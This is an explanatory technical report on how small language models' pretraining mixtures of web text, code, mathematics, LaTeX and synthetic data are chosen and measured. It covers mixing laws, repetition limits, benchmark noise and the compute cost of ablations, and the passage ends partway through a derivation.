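# Pretraining data mixtures for small language models: hedging across code, mathematics, LaTeX, web text and synthetic data

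## What a pretraining mixture is and how its effects are measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of its training. At each position in a very large body of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The token budget is the total number of tokens the network processes during pretraining. Builders fix it early because the cost of the run grows with it.

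The pretraining mixture is the proportions of web pages, computer code, mathematics, scientific papers and machine-written text in a model's training data. The choice matters most for small models, here meaning those with roughly 100 million to 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Most of their developers cannot afford to try many mixtures, so they tend to include enough data from several domains that the model is not useless at any of them. This report calls that habit "hedging", which is not an established technical term.

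### From a list of shares to a stream of text

A domain is a group of documents that the builder treats as one source. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that domains are usually defined by the origin of the data, with GitHub files in one domain and crawled web pages in another. The survey represents a mixture as a vector $k = (k_1, \ldots, k_n)$ of non-negative weights that sum to 1, where $k_i$ is the probability of sampling from domain $i$. A static mixture keeps the same vector for the whole training run, while a dynamic mixture changes it during the run.

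The shares in the mixture vector count tokens, but a data loader picks whole documents, so sampling has to account for document length. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe every step for a model of 1.6 billion parameters that they trained on 400 billion tokens. The loader picks the domain of the next document at random, with a probability proportional to the domain's share divided by its mean document length. It then joins the documents end to end with a separator between them and cuts the result into windows of 4,096 tokens.

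Dividing by document length substantially changes how often each source is sampled. Proof-Pile-2, a collection of scientific and mathematical text, has an 8% share of the tokens and averages 6,743 tokens per document, against 1,252 for the main web source. It therefore needs only about 1.6% of the documents drawn. If it had received 8% of the draws, it would have supplied nearly a third of the training tokens.

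The shares in the configuration file (the configured shares) can differ from those the model trains on (the realised shares). In *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps—or One*, Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained a 0.7-billion-parameter diffusion model for code. Diffusion models refine all positions of a passage in parallel instead of producing one token after another. They set the web share to 20%, but when they counted the tokens afterwards, it was 24.6%. Mathematics was 15.7% instead of 18%, while code was almost exactly the configured 50%. Over 328 billion tokens, the web excess comes to about 15 billion tokens.

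The paper gives no cause for the gap. Documents were sampled before being packed into windows, so a wrong figure for average document length could have produced it, but this is a guess. A difference of two or three points between two published mixtures means little unless someone counted the tokens.

### The five ingredients

Filtered web text takes the largest share in most general-purpose mixtures. Builders start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, and discard most of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that filtering and removing duplicates cut the web documents for Dolma 3, the open dataset behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, from 252.6 billion to 9.7 billion.

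Code means source files, mostly from public GitHub repositories. Stack-Edu, an open example, contains the files that a filter rated as educational in a large GitHub collection. It is still used, for instance in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

Mathematical text consists largely of web pages with explanations, problems and worked solutions. FineMath gathers such pages from Common Crawl and reprocesses them to preserve the formulas when converting to plain text.

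LaTeX is the markup language mathematicians and physicists use to typeset their papers. The arXiv part of Proof-Pile-2 contains papers as LaTeX source, and *Olmo 3* includes it mainly because it preserves the original notation. Text extracted from PDFs is a different kind of data, even when the subject is the same, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) lists LaTeX source and PDF text separately.

Synthetic text is text written by a model. It includes rephrased data, which a model produces by rewriting existing documents in another style or format. Instruction data consists of requests or questions with answers, written by people or models. In the Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, which the Olmo 3 team used in a later phase of training, about 58% of the 100 billion tokens come from sources labelled synthetic, and about 6% are instruction data.

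These labels overlap, so data that one paper calls "web" may be called "synthetic" in another. The web portion of *K2-Horizon* includes the public collection Nemotron-CC. About three quarters of the tokens kept from Nemotron-CC are rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs that a model generated from web pages.

### One budget worked through

As an illustration, a model of 1 billion parameters might be trained on 100 billion tokens, divided into shares of 70, 12, 5, 3 and 10%. These figures are not far from practice. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the main pretraining mixtures of three open models and finds that they contain 77 to 93% web text, 6 to 12% code and 1 to 3% mathematics.

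An epoch is one full pass over a dataset, so the number of epochs is the share times the budget, divided by the size of the dataset. The figures in the last column are for a builder who has only 2 billion tokens of the domain.

| Domain | Share | Tokens | Epochs over a 2-billion-token dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 70% | 70 billion | 35 |
| Code | 12% | 12 billion | 6 |
| Mathematical text | 5% | 5 billion | 2.5 |
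| LaTeX and scientific papers | 3% | 3 billion | 1.5 |
| Synthetic and instruction data | 10% | 10 billion | 5 |

The 35 epochs for web text are hypothetical, because nobody has so little of it. The 2.5 epochs for mathematics are realistic for a narrow, carefully chosen collection. FineMath's higher-rated pages hold 34 billion tokens, so training on the same 5 billion tokens from them would be only 0.15 of an epoch.

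A source's share of the mixture therefore doesn't determine how often it is repeated. FineMath makes up just 2.6% of the main Olmo 3 mixture, but the budget is 5.9 trillion tokens, so it is repeated for about four and a half epochs. That is thirty times the repetition of the previous example, at half the share. Donaghy and colleagues made each share proportional to the size of its source, so every source ran for 0.89 of an epoch and no document was repeated.

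### Benchmarks, chance and bits per byte

The mixture clearly affects a model's weights. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) trained 300 small models that shared everything except the mixture used in the last 15% of training. Among the runs on a single domain, which they repeated four times each, the choice of domain explained more than 85% of the variation in the weights. It is much harder to tell whether a given change in the weights is an improvement. To judge that, builders mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Seven benchmarks recur in the research on mixtures.

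| Benchmark | What it tests | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge across 57 subjects | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense, by choosing how an everyday scene continues | 25% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense about everyday objects | 50% |
| ARC | School science questions | about 25% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic | near 0 |
| MATH | Competition problems in mathematics | near 0 |
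| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions from a description | near 0 |

The last column gives the chance level, and small models often score close to it. OPEN-1B scored 25.9% on MMLU and 1.5% on GSM8K. Donaghy and colleagues compared it with OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model trained on ten times as many tokens, which scored 26.9% and 3.3%. The same two models scored 48.6% and 67.5% on HellaSwag, so they clearly differ, but their MMLU scores are only one point apart.

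Part of the trouble is the question format. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options labelled A to D and the model has to produce a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the options, and the evaluator checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the text of the right answer. Models do poorly at answering with letters early in training, so Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recommends the cloze format for small test runs. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from 26 models of 2 billion parameters, and finds that multiple choice becomes more informative as models improve. The MMLU scores above came from the multiple-choice format, so they may understate the two models' knowledge.

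Scores also vary between checkpoints of the same training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model at its last 30 saved checkpoints, and its accuracy on the harder part of ARC varied by 1.7 points. A one-point gain from a different mixture on that test may therefore be noise.

Bits per byte avoids some of these problems. It measures how poorly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

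$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the loss to bits, and the first factor converts it from per token to per byte, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. OPEN-1B finished with a loss of 2.58 on held-out text, or 3.72 bits per token. Assuming an average of 4.5 bytes per token, that is 0.83 bits per byte.

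Evaluators apply bits per byte to a benchmark by computing it on the correct answers alone. Models that solve no MATH problems can still differ in the probability they assign to the correct solutions, so evaluators can compare them long before they produce a correct answer. Heineman and colleagues quantified the benefit with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest score gap between any two models trained on different data, and the noise is the variation in score between late checkpoints of one run, both relative to the average score. For 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, switching from the usual score to bits per byte raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 1.9 to 88.6 on MATH.

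In the same study, models of 150 million parameters and models of 1 billion ranked pairs of datasets in the same order 51% of the time when compared on the usual MATH score, which is about what chance would give. Measuring bits per byte on MATH instead raised agreement to 90%. It brought no such gain on PIQA, where small models already score above chance.

This measure depends on the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, not on whether the model can produce a correct one. A correct Python function, for example, may look nothing like the reference. Losses are also comparable only when every model is evaluated on the same text. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because Wikipedia's next token is easier to predict, so the lower loss does not show that the Wikipedia model is more capable.

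### Fixed-budget and additive comparisons

Researchers measure what a domain contributes by running ablations, which are test runs that change one ingredient and keep everything else the same. Each ablation requires another training run. When the ingredient is a domain's share of the mixture, keeping everything else the same can mean fixing either the total number of tokens or the number of tokens from every other domain. Suppose the builder above wants to double the 5 billion tokens of mathematics. A fixed-budget comparison keeps the total at 100 billion, so 5 billion tokens of something else, such as web text, must be removed. An additive comparison removes nothing, so the total grows to 105 billion. Mathematics then makes up 9.5% of the mixture, and the web share falls from 70% to 66.7% even though the model trains on the same amount of web text.

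Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used both designs, training models of 374 million parameters with five random seeds per mixture. In the fixed-budget runs, which they call "competitive", they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from 0 to 90%. In the additive runs, they kept 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and added code until it made up half of a 264-billion-token total.

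On multi-digit arithmetic, the fixed-budget runs improved until code filled 40 to 50% of the budget, then tended to get worse. The additive runs improved modestly throughout. These results are compatible because the additive runs stopped at 50% code, about where the decline begins in the fixed-budget runs. That decline could come from too much code or too little ordinary text, and a fixed-budget comparison cannot separate the two.

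The additive design has the opposite weakness, because a model with extra code has also trained for longer, and longer training usually helps by itself. Petty and colleagues controlled for this by also training models on ordinary text alone, with the same total number of tokens as each additive mixture. Without such controls, an additive result cannot show that the added domain helped more than the same number of extra tokens of anything else. For a builder whose budget is already set, the fixed-budget comparison is the relevant one, provided that researchers report which domain was reduced to make room.

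## How a domain's share changes what a small model learns

With a fixed budget, changing one domain's share moves the loss on several domains at once. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found a formula that predicts those movements from a modest number of test runs. It gives the loss on held-out text from domain $i$:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i\, e^{\,t_{i1} r_1 + t_{i2} r_2 + \cdots + t_{in} r_n}$$

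Here $r_j$ is the share of training domain $j$, and $n$ is the number of domains. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate separately for each model size and token budget. No mixture brings the loss below $c_i$. The constant $k_i$, which is unrelated to the mixture vector $k$ used earlier, is positive and scales the part of the loss above $c_i$. Each $t_{ij}$ measures how training text from domain $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$.

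A negative $t_{ij}$ suggests that domain $j$ helps with domain $i$, and a positive one that it hurts, but the sign alone is not enough to tell, because only the differences between the constants for a given $i$ affect the prediction. The shares sum to 1, so adding the same number to every $t_{ij}$ multiplies the exponential by a constant, which a change in $k_i$ cancels exactly. Whether code helps domain $i$ therefore depends on what it replaces. For example, moving one percentage point of the budget from books to code changes the logarithm of $L_i - c_i$ by $(t_{i,\text{code}} - t_{i,\text{books}})/100$.

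The exponential shape came from a pilot with two domains, GitHub code and web pages. Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, with code shares from 25 to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as the share rose. They rejected the power law, the usual shape in this field, because it gives an infinite loss at a share of zero, whereas models that have seen no code can still predict code tolerably from what they learned from other data.

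To test the full formula, they added books as a third domain, trained on 32 mixtures, estimated the constants from 24 of them and predicted the other eight. The average error on code was 0.037, where guessing the middle of the observed range would have been off by 0.88. On books and web pages it was below 0.01, compared with 0.13 and 0.10 for guessing. They also used the formula to choose a mixture for a larger run, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The result matched what they estimated the default mixture would reach with 48% more training.

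### The first few percent

This example uses invented constants and a mixture of only web text and code. For code, the floor is 1.0, $k = 2$ and $t = -5$ for the code share. For web text, the floor is 2.8, $k = 1$ and $t = -4$ for the web share. Each domain affects the other only by taking up room in the mixture.

| Code share | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.82 |
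| 5% | 2.56 | 2.82 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.83 |
| 20% | 1.74 | 2.84 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 1.04 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 1.01 | 3.80 |

Raising code from 0 to 5% of the mixture lowers the loss on code by 0.44 and raises the loss on web text by 0.004. Going from 45 to 50% lowers the loss on code by only 0.05 and raises the loss on web text by 0.02. The first points help most because each one removes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the loss on code and the lowest value it can reach.

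If the builder cares mostly about web text and gives code a weight of 10% in the average loss, the best code share is 30%. Any share from 20 to 40% gives an average loss within about 0.01 of the minimum.

The three-domain test varied shares in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so it measured nothing between zero and 12.5%. The curve is steepest and least certain in that range, which is also where most specialised domains in real mixtures fall.

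### Why small models face sharper trade-offs

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of where such curves come from. They treat a domain as a long list of skills in which the $k$-th most common appears with probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha > 1$. A model with room for $N$ skills learns the $N$ most common, and the loss from the rest is proportional to $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Domains share common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, but differ in their rare ones. A model trained only on web text therefore learns the skills that code shares with other domains. The rare skills of code and mathematics have to fit into the same limited capacity, so raising one domain's share displaces some of the other's rare skills, an effect Dai and Zheng call capacity competition.

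They add a second effect, which is that even a skill within the model's capacity leaves some loss until it has appeared often enough in training. The best mixture therefore gives extra weight to domains that are harder to learn. The assumption that rare skills never overlap is false for code and mathematics, but in simulated data the predictions stayed accurate when 40% of the rare skills were shared.

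Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, turned the same idea into a formula that includes model size. They assume that the loss on a domain falls as $A/m^{a}$, where $m$ is the capacity devoted to it, and that training divides the total capacity to minimise the average loss over the mixture. If the domains are equally difficult, each domain's capacity is proportional to its share of the tokens raised to the power $1/(a+1)$. With $a = 0.3$, a domain with 10% of the tokens gets about 16% of the capacity, and one with 1% gets nearly 3%.

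That is a favourable rate for small domains, but 16% of a model of 100 million parameters is only 16 million. Under the same assumptions, a model ten times larger has half as much loss left above the floor in every domain. A given change in the shares therefore moves the losses about twice as much in the smaller model. Solving the allocation problem approximately gives the law itself:

$$L(r, N) = C + \sum_{i} \frac{K_i}{\eta_i(r)^{\alpha_i}\, N^{\beta_i}}$$

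$N$ is the model size, and $\eta_i(r)$ is the weight that the mixture gives to component $i$ of the data. The components are statistical groupings that the fit infers, and using five worked best. $C$, $K_i$, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are constants. The best mixture shifts as the model grows unless every $\beta_i$ is the same.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that capacity does shift. They trained models of three sizes on one fixed mixture of mathematics and knowledge text, meaning textbooks and reference works. Going from the small to the large model improved the loss 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium on mathematics, and 4.3 times as much on knowledge text. The difference between these ratios suggests that the extra capacity did not go to both domains in proportion, but it is not conclusive, since the two domains could simply have different exponents $a$.

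To estimate the constants, they used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in six sizes. At each size they tried 11 mixtures in a final phase of 20 billion tokens: a reference mixture and ten variants, each with the share of one of the five domains raised or lowered by a fifth. They then predicted the best mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active per token. The predicted mixture averaged 53.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% and 51.9% for mixtures from two earlier laws and 51.4% for a mixture tuned on small models and carried over unchanged. The lead over the next-best mixture is small, and the new law also benefited from better-chosen test runs.

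As model size increases, the predicted best share of knowledge text rises, and the predicted best shares of mathematics and code fall. A small model gets less out of knowledge text, so its builder should use relatively more mathematics and code than for a larger model, at least in the late phase of training that these runs covered.

### When a small share teaches nothing

A domain that makes up a few percent of the mixture can teach a model none of its facts, even though the two-domain example suggests that such a small share helps a lot. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed these with educational web pages, trained on 32 billion tokens, and tested whether the model could complete sentences such as "Gracie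 Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

With 320,000 biographies, a model of 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when their share of the training data was 25% or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a model of 410 million parameters stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. The two thresholds are not comparable, because the larger model had four times as many people to learn. Fixing the share and varying the model size produced the same kind of jump in accuracy.

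At a share of 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even when the team trained the smaller model sixteen times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy depended on how often a fact appeared per token of training, and a large total number of exposures could not make up for a low rate.

The explanation is again about capacity. Let $r$ be the share of biographies, $p$ the frequency of each fact within them, and $N$ the model's capacity. Storing one more bit of biographical fact lowers the average loss by $r p$, and this value stays constant until the model has stored them all. Spending the bit on web text lowers the loss by $(1-r) A \alpha N^{-\alpha-1}$, if the loss on web text falls as $A N^{-\alpha}$. In a small model web text is always the better use, so no capacity goes to the biographies. They become worth storing only once

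$$\frac{r}{1-r}\, p > A \alpha N^{-\alpha-1}$$

All the facts have the same frequency, so they cross this threshold together, and recall rises suddenly instead of gradually. For small shares, the threshold is proportional to $1/(p N^{\alpha+1})$.

Gu and colleagues tested the exponent with 10,000 biographies of widely varying frequency that together made up 1% of the mixture. The lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, compared with the 1.28 that the theory predicted. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families of open models, using the page views of Wikipedia articles as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training data.

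These jumps are compatible with the smooth curves of Ye and colleagues. A real domain contains facts and techniques that occur at many different frequencies, and each has its own threshold. As the domain's share rises, they cross their thresholds one after another, so the average loss falls smoothly. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in mixed data such as Wikipedia. They also found a jump outside biographies. When they inserted exercises on the slope of a line into a collection of mathematical web pages, small models showed the same sudden transition on that one skill.

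The theory also implies that if a model cannot learn a dataset at the share available, deleting part of the dataset can help, because the remaining facts then come up more often. Experiments supported this. At a 30% share of biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none, and its average on five general benchmarks dropped by 2.1 points. Keeping just over half of the biographies raised recall to 39.8%, with a smaller loss on the general benchmarks. Keeping 62.5% left recall at nearly zero.

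Rewriting facts more briefly works for the same reason. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 10% Wikipedia biographies. They then added short entries containing only each person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the total share at 10%. When the short entries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned about twenty times as many facts.

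### Domains that help each other

Besides competing for space in the mixture, domains can help or hurt each other. Ye and colleagues estimated constants for these effects across five broad kinds of text. Most pairs had little effect on each other, and the loss on a domain depended mainly on its own share. But dialogue helped with internet text, and symbolic data (code and mathematics) hurt prose.

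Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such effects in 52 open models of 70 million to 20 billion parameters whose mixtures are public. They sorted the training data into eight domains and fitted a formula to scores on 11 benchmarks. Each domain in the formula can raise or lower the rate at which additional tokens reduce the loss on a benchmark. An extra term for each pair of domains captures gains that appear only when both are present.

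Composition mattered most for programming. Model size and token count alone explained 41% of the variation in HumanEval scores on models left out of the fit, and adding the domains to the fit raised this to 92%. Doubling the tokens cut the reducible loss on HumanEval by about 27% for models trained on one full mixture, but by about 12% when the mixture had no code.

Among the pairs, code with scientific text and code with mathematics had the strongest positive terms, and mathematics with books had the clearest negative one. The evidence for these pair effects is thin, since adding them raised the median share of variation explained only from 90.6% to 91.2%. The models also differ in just a few ways, which makes it hard to separate the effects of domains whose shares rise and fall together. The fitted effect of mathematics on HumanEval is nearly three times that of code, which is implausible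 as a causal effect.

Hamidieh and colleagues therefore trained new models on the mixtures their formula predicted would be best or worst for a given benchmark, and on a balanced mixture with equal shares. The figures are in bits per byte, where lower is better, for models with 150 million parameters. IFEval, in the last row, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer.

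| Benchmark | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The mixture predicted to be best beat the one predicted to be worst every time, both here and with models of 30 million parameters. The balanced mixture did not always score between them. It came last on GSM8K, and in the 30-million-parameter runs it beat the predicted best on IFEval. The predictions used only the effects of single domains, so these runs do not test whether code and mathematics together help more than the sum of their separate effects. The runs do support the simpler claim that code and mathematics help with programming. The controlled experiments on code in a later section are better evidence of what code adds.

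### Repetition as the limit on scarce domains

A formula may give a domain a 10% share when the domain doesn't have enough text to fill it. The builder then has to train on the same text for several passes, or epochs. The usual advice to stop at about four comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on web text, repeating the whole dataset. A model of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

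They summarised the results by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ the number of passes after the first, the effective number of tokens is

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where $R^{*}$ came out at about 15. For a dataset of 1 billion tokens, this gives the following values.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
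|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 billion | 1.97 billion |
| 4 | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 8 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 16 | 16 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 40 | 40 billion | 14.9 billion |

However long the training, the total never exceeds 16 billion.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that the best number of passes over a scarce domain was much higher in mixtures. The number that gave the lowest loss on that domain grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. The study used more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, and each mixture combined one scarce domain with enough web text that the web text never repeated. The scarce domains included German, French and Swahili, mathematical web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia, usually cut down to between 10 million and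 1 billion tokens.

The corresponding shares were often small. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German data. When the share was too high for the size of the dataset, the loss on German fell at first and then rose as the model began to memorise the text. The loss began to rise after fewer passes in larger models, but their best loss was still lower.

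The two rules conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. Repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to about four passes. When there is no new text, further repetition stops helping after 15 to 20 passes. By that second standard, Muennighoff and colleagues also found useful gains up to about 16 passes.

The rest of the mixture matters too. When the whole dataset repeats, a model on its twentieth pass sees nothing new. In the German example, more than 90% of the tokens were still fresh English text, which kept improving the model and delayed memorisation. Sedova and colleagues' own formula accounts for this by letting the contribution of the plentiful text keep growing while the effective data from the scarce domain levels off as above.

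Even for a single dataset, the best number of passes varies with model size. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. In separate runs, they found that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after about $2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$ passes, where $D/N$ is the number of training tokens per parameter. That gives five to six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about eight at 100. Builders often train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, so they have more room to repeat. The repeats should be spread out, however, because going over one part of the data several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte for the same number of passes.

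For a hedged mixture, 15 to 20 passes is better treated as an upper limit than as a target, because Sedova and colleagues chose that range to minimise loss on the scarce domain, without counting any harm to the others. Suppose a builder has 200 million tokens of specialised text and a training budget of 100 billion. Twenty passes would fill 4% of the budget, and four passes would fill 0.8%. A test run on a tenth of the budget with the same 4% share would make only two passes. This difference in repetition is one reason small experiments can lead builders to choose the wrong mixture, as *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows.

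Loosening a domain's filter is often better than adding passes over the same data. Sedova and colleagues compared quality thresholds for web text, using models of about 100 million parameters. The best 1% of documents contained 26 million tokens, and the lowest loss they could reach with it by the end of a 30-billion-token run was 2.80. Documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which were slightly worse but far more plentiful, brought the loss down to 2.33.

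## Why builders spread the budget when they cannot test it

A builder with enough money could measure curves like those in the previous section for every domain and calculate the best shares. Few can, because testing and debugging may take more than half as much compute as training the final model. Hugging Face reported the compute it used for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The main training run took 276,480 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Ablations took another 115,200, and an unplanned restart and debugging took 46,080. Together, these extras came to 161,280 GPU hours, or 58% of the main run. The team ran more than 100 ablations, so each took at most about 1,150 GPU hours on average.

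### What a small team can pay for

In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, Thomas puts the rent for a machine with eight H100 GPUs at about 24 dollars an hour. At that rate, SmolLM3's extra hours would cost nearly half a million dollars. Hugging Face's standard small test, which trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, takes about a day and a half on such a machine and would cost nearly 900 dollars. Comparing two mixtures takes two of these runs.

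Thomas had one gaming graphics card and used it to train a model of 163 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens in just over 48 hours. Comparing ten mixtures at full size would have taken nearly three weeks on that card. Thomas also cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project, whose smaller model costs about 100 dollars to train.

*Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes NanoColibri, a mixture-of-experts model that a few volunteers trained by taking turns on rented GPUs. The whole project cost $180 to $260, less than a third of the price of one standard Hugging Face test.

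| Project | Parameters | Training tokens | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 437,760 GPU hours, including tests |
| NanoColibri | 2.7 billion, 0.34 billion active per token | 5.4 billion | about 90 H100 hours |
| nanochat, smaller model | 561 million | 11.2 billion | about 32 H100 hours |
| Thomas's model | 163 million | 3.2 billion | about 48 hours on one RTX 3090 |

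The NanoColibri volunteers pretrained their model only on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with almost no fiction. The model scored 26.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels. An older model with 256 million parameters, trained on about as many tokens as NanoColibri, scored 29.3%, although NanoColibri beat it on five of the other six benchmarks. The volunteers think the missing fiction is at least part of the reason for the lower LAMBADA score. A modest share of books might have narrowed the gap, but the volunteers had no budget to test this beforehand.

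### Why cheap tests miss small differences

Even a builder who can do a few small runs may not get a clear answer from them. Hugging Face leaves GSM8K and HumanEval out of its 1-billion-parameter tests. HumanEval is too hard for small models, and it has only 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.6 points. If a model can solve about 10% of such problems, the small number of problems alone gives its score a standard error of 2.3 points.

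Bits per byte helps rank datasets, as the earlier results on MATH showed. In the same comparison of small and larger models, Heineman and colleagues found that switching to bits per byte raised the share of dataset pairs ranked correctly from 46% to 76.7% on GSM8K and from 74.3% to 95.7% on HumanEval.

A better ranking on bits per byte does not necessarily mean a better ranking on solved problems. The models in that comparison came from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models from the probability that smaller models gave to correct answers. The predictions ranked about 80% of pairs correctly on two code benchmarks, but barely beat chance on two mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics predictions passed 80% only when the larger models were also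 scored by probability. Models of this size solve so few of the problems that their accuracy ranking is probably mostly noise.

Benchmark scores also depend on the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied by 2 to 4 points, and it still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag was among the steadier benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between repeated runs at 1 billion parameters.

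Even the direction of an effect can depend on the random seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested a short phase of artificial data before normal pretraining, using models of 3 billion parameters. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the apparent effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 across seeds. The scores of the models without the extra phase spanned 1.6 points.

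More runs reduce this noise, but slowly. If repeated runs of one mixture have a standard deviation of $s$, and the builder trains $n$ models on each of two mixtures, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $s = 2$ points and one run per mixture, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures is 2.8 points. The builder needs 32 runs per mixture for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. With $s = 0.5$, two runs per mixture are enough, so the choice of benchmark can matter more than the number of runs.

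Small tests can detect large effects. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points from adding synthetic text to web pages, with standard deviations between seeds of only 0.16 to 0.49. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two methods of cleaning web pages, using 400-million-parameter models and five seeds per method. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and the worst run with the better method beat the best run with the other. In both papers, a large part of the training text differed between the compared models. Moving code from 8 to 12% of a mixture changes much less of the text, so its effect on a benchmark average is likely to be much smaller.

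DataDecide gives the best overall estimate of how far small tests can be trusted. The dataset that ranked higher with models of 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs, on an average of ten benchmarks. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did better with the same compute. If errors were independent, a builder who made five such choices would get all five right about a third of the time. Most of the errors are probably between datasets that perform similarly, where a wrong choice matters little. The study took about 820,000 H100 hours, nearly twice SmolLM3's total, so few teams could repeat it for their own candidate mixtures.

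Running more seeds would not fix other mistakes. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on a well-known web dataset and on a version they had deduplicated further. They used two similar learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights). The original dataset gave lower loss and higher average benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the further deduplicated version did better on both measures at the higher rate.

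To explain the reversal, Wang and colleagues consider a single update with learning rate $\eta$. It changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

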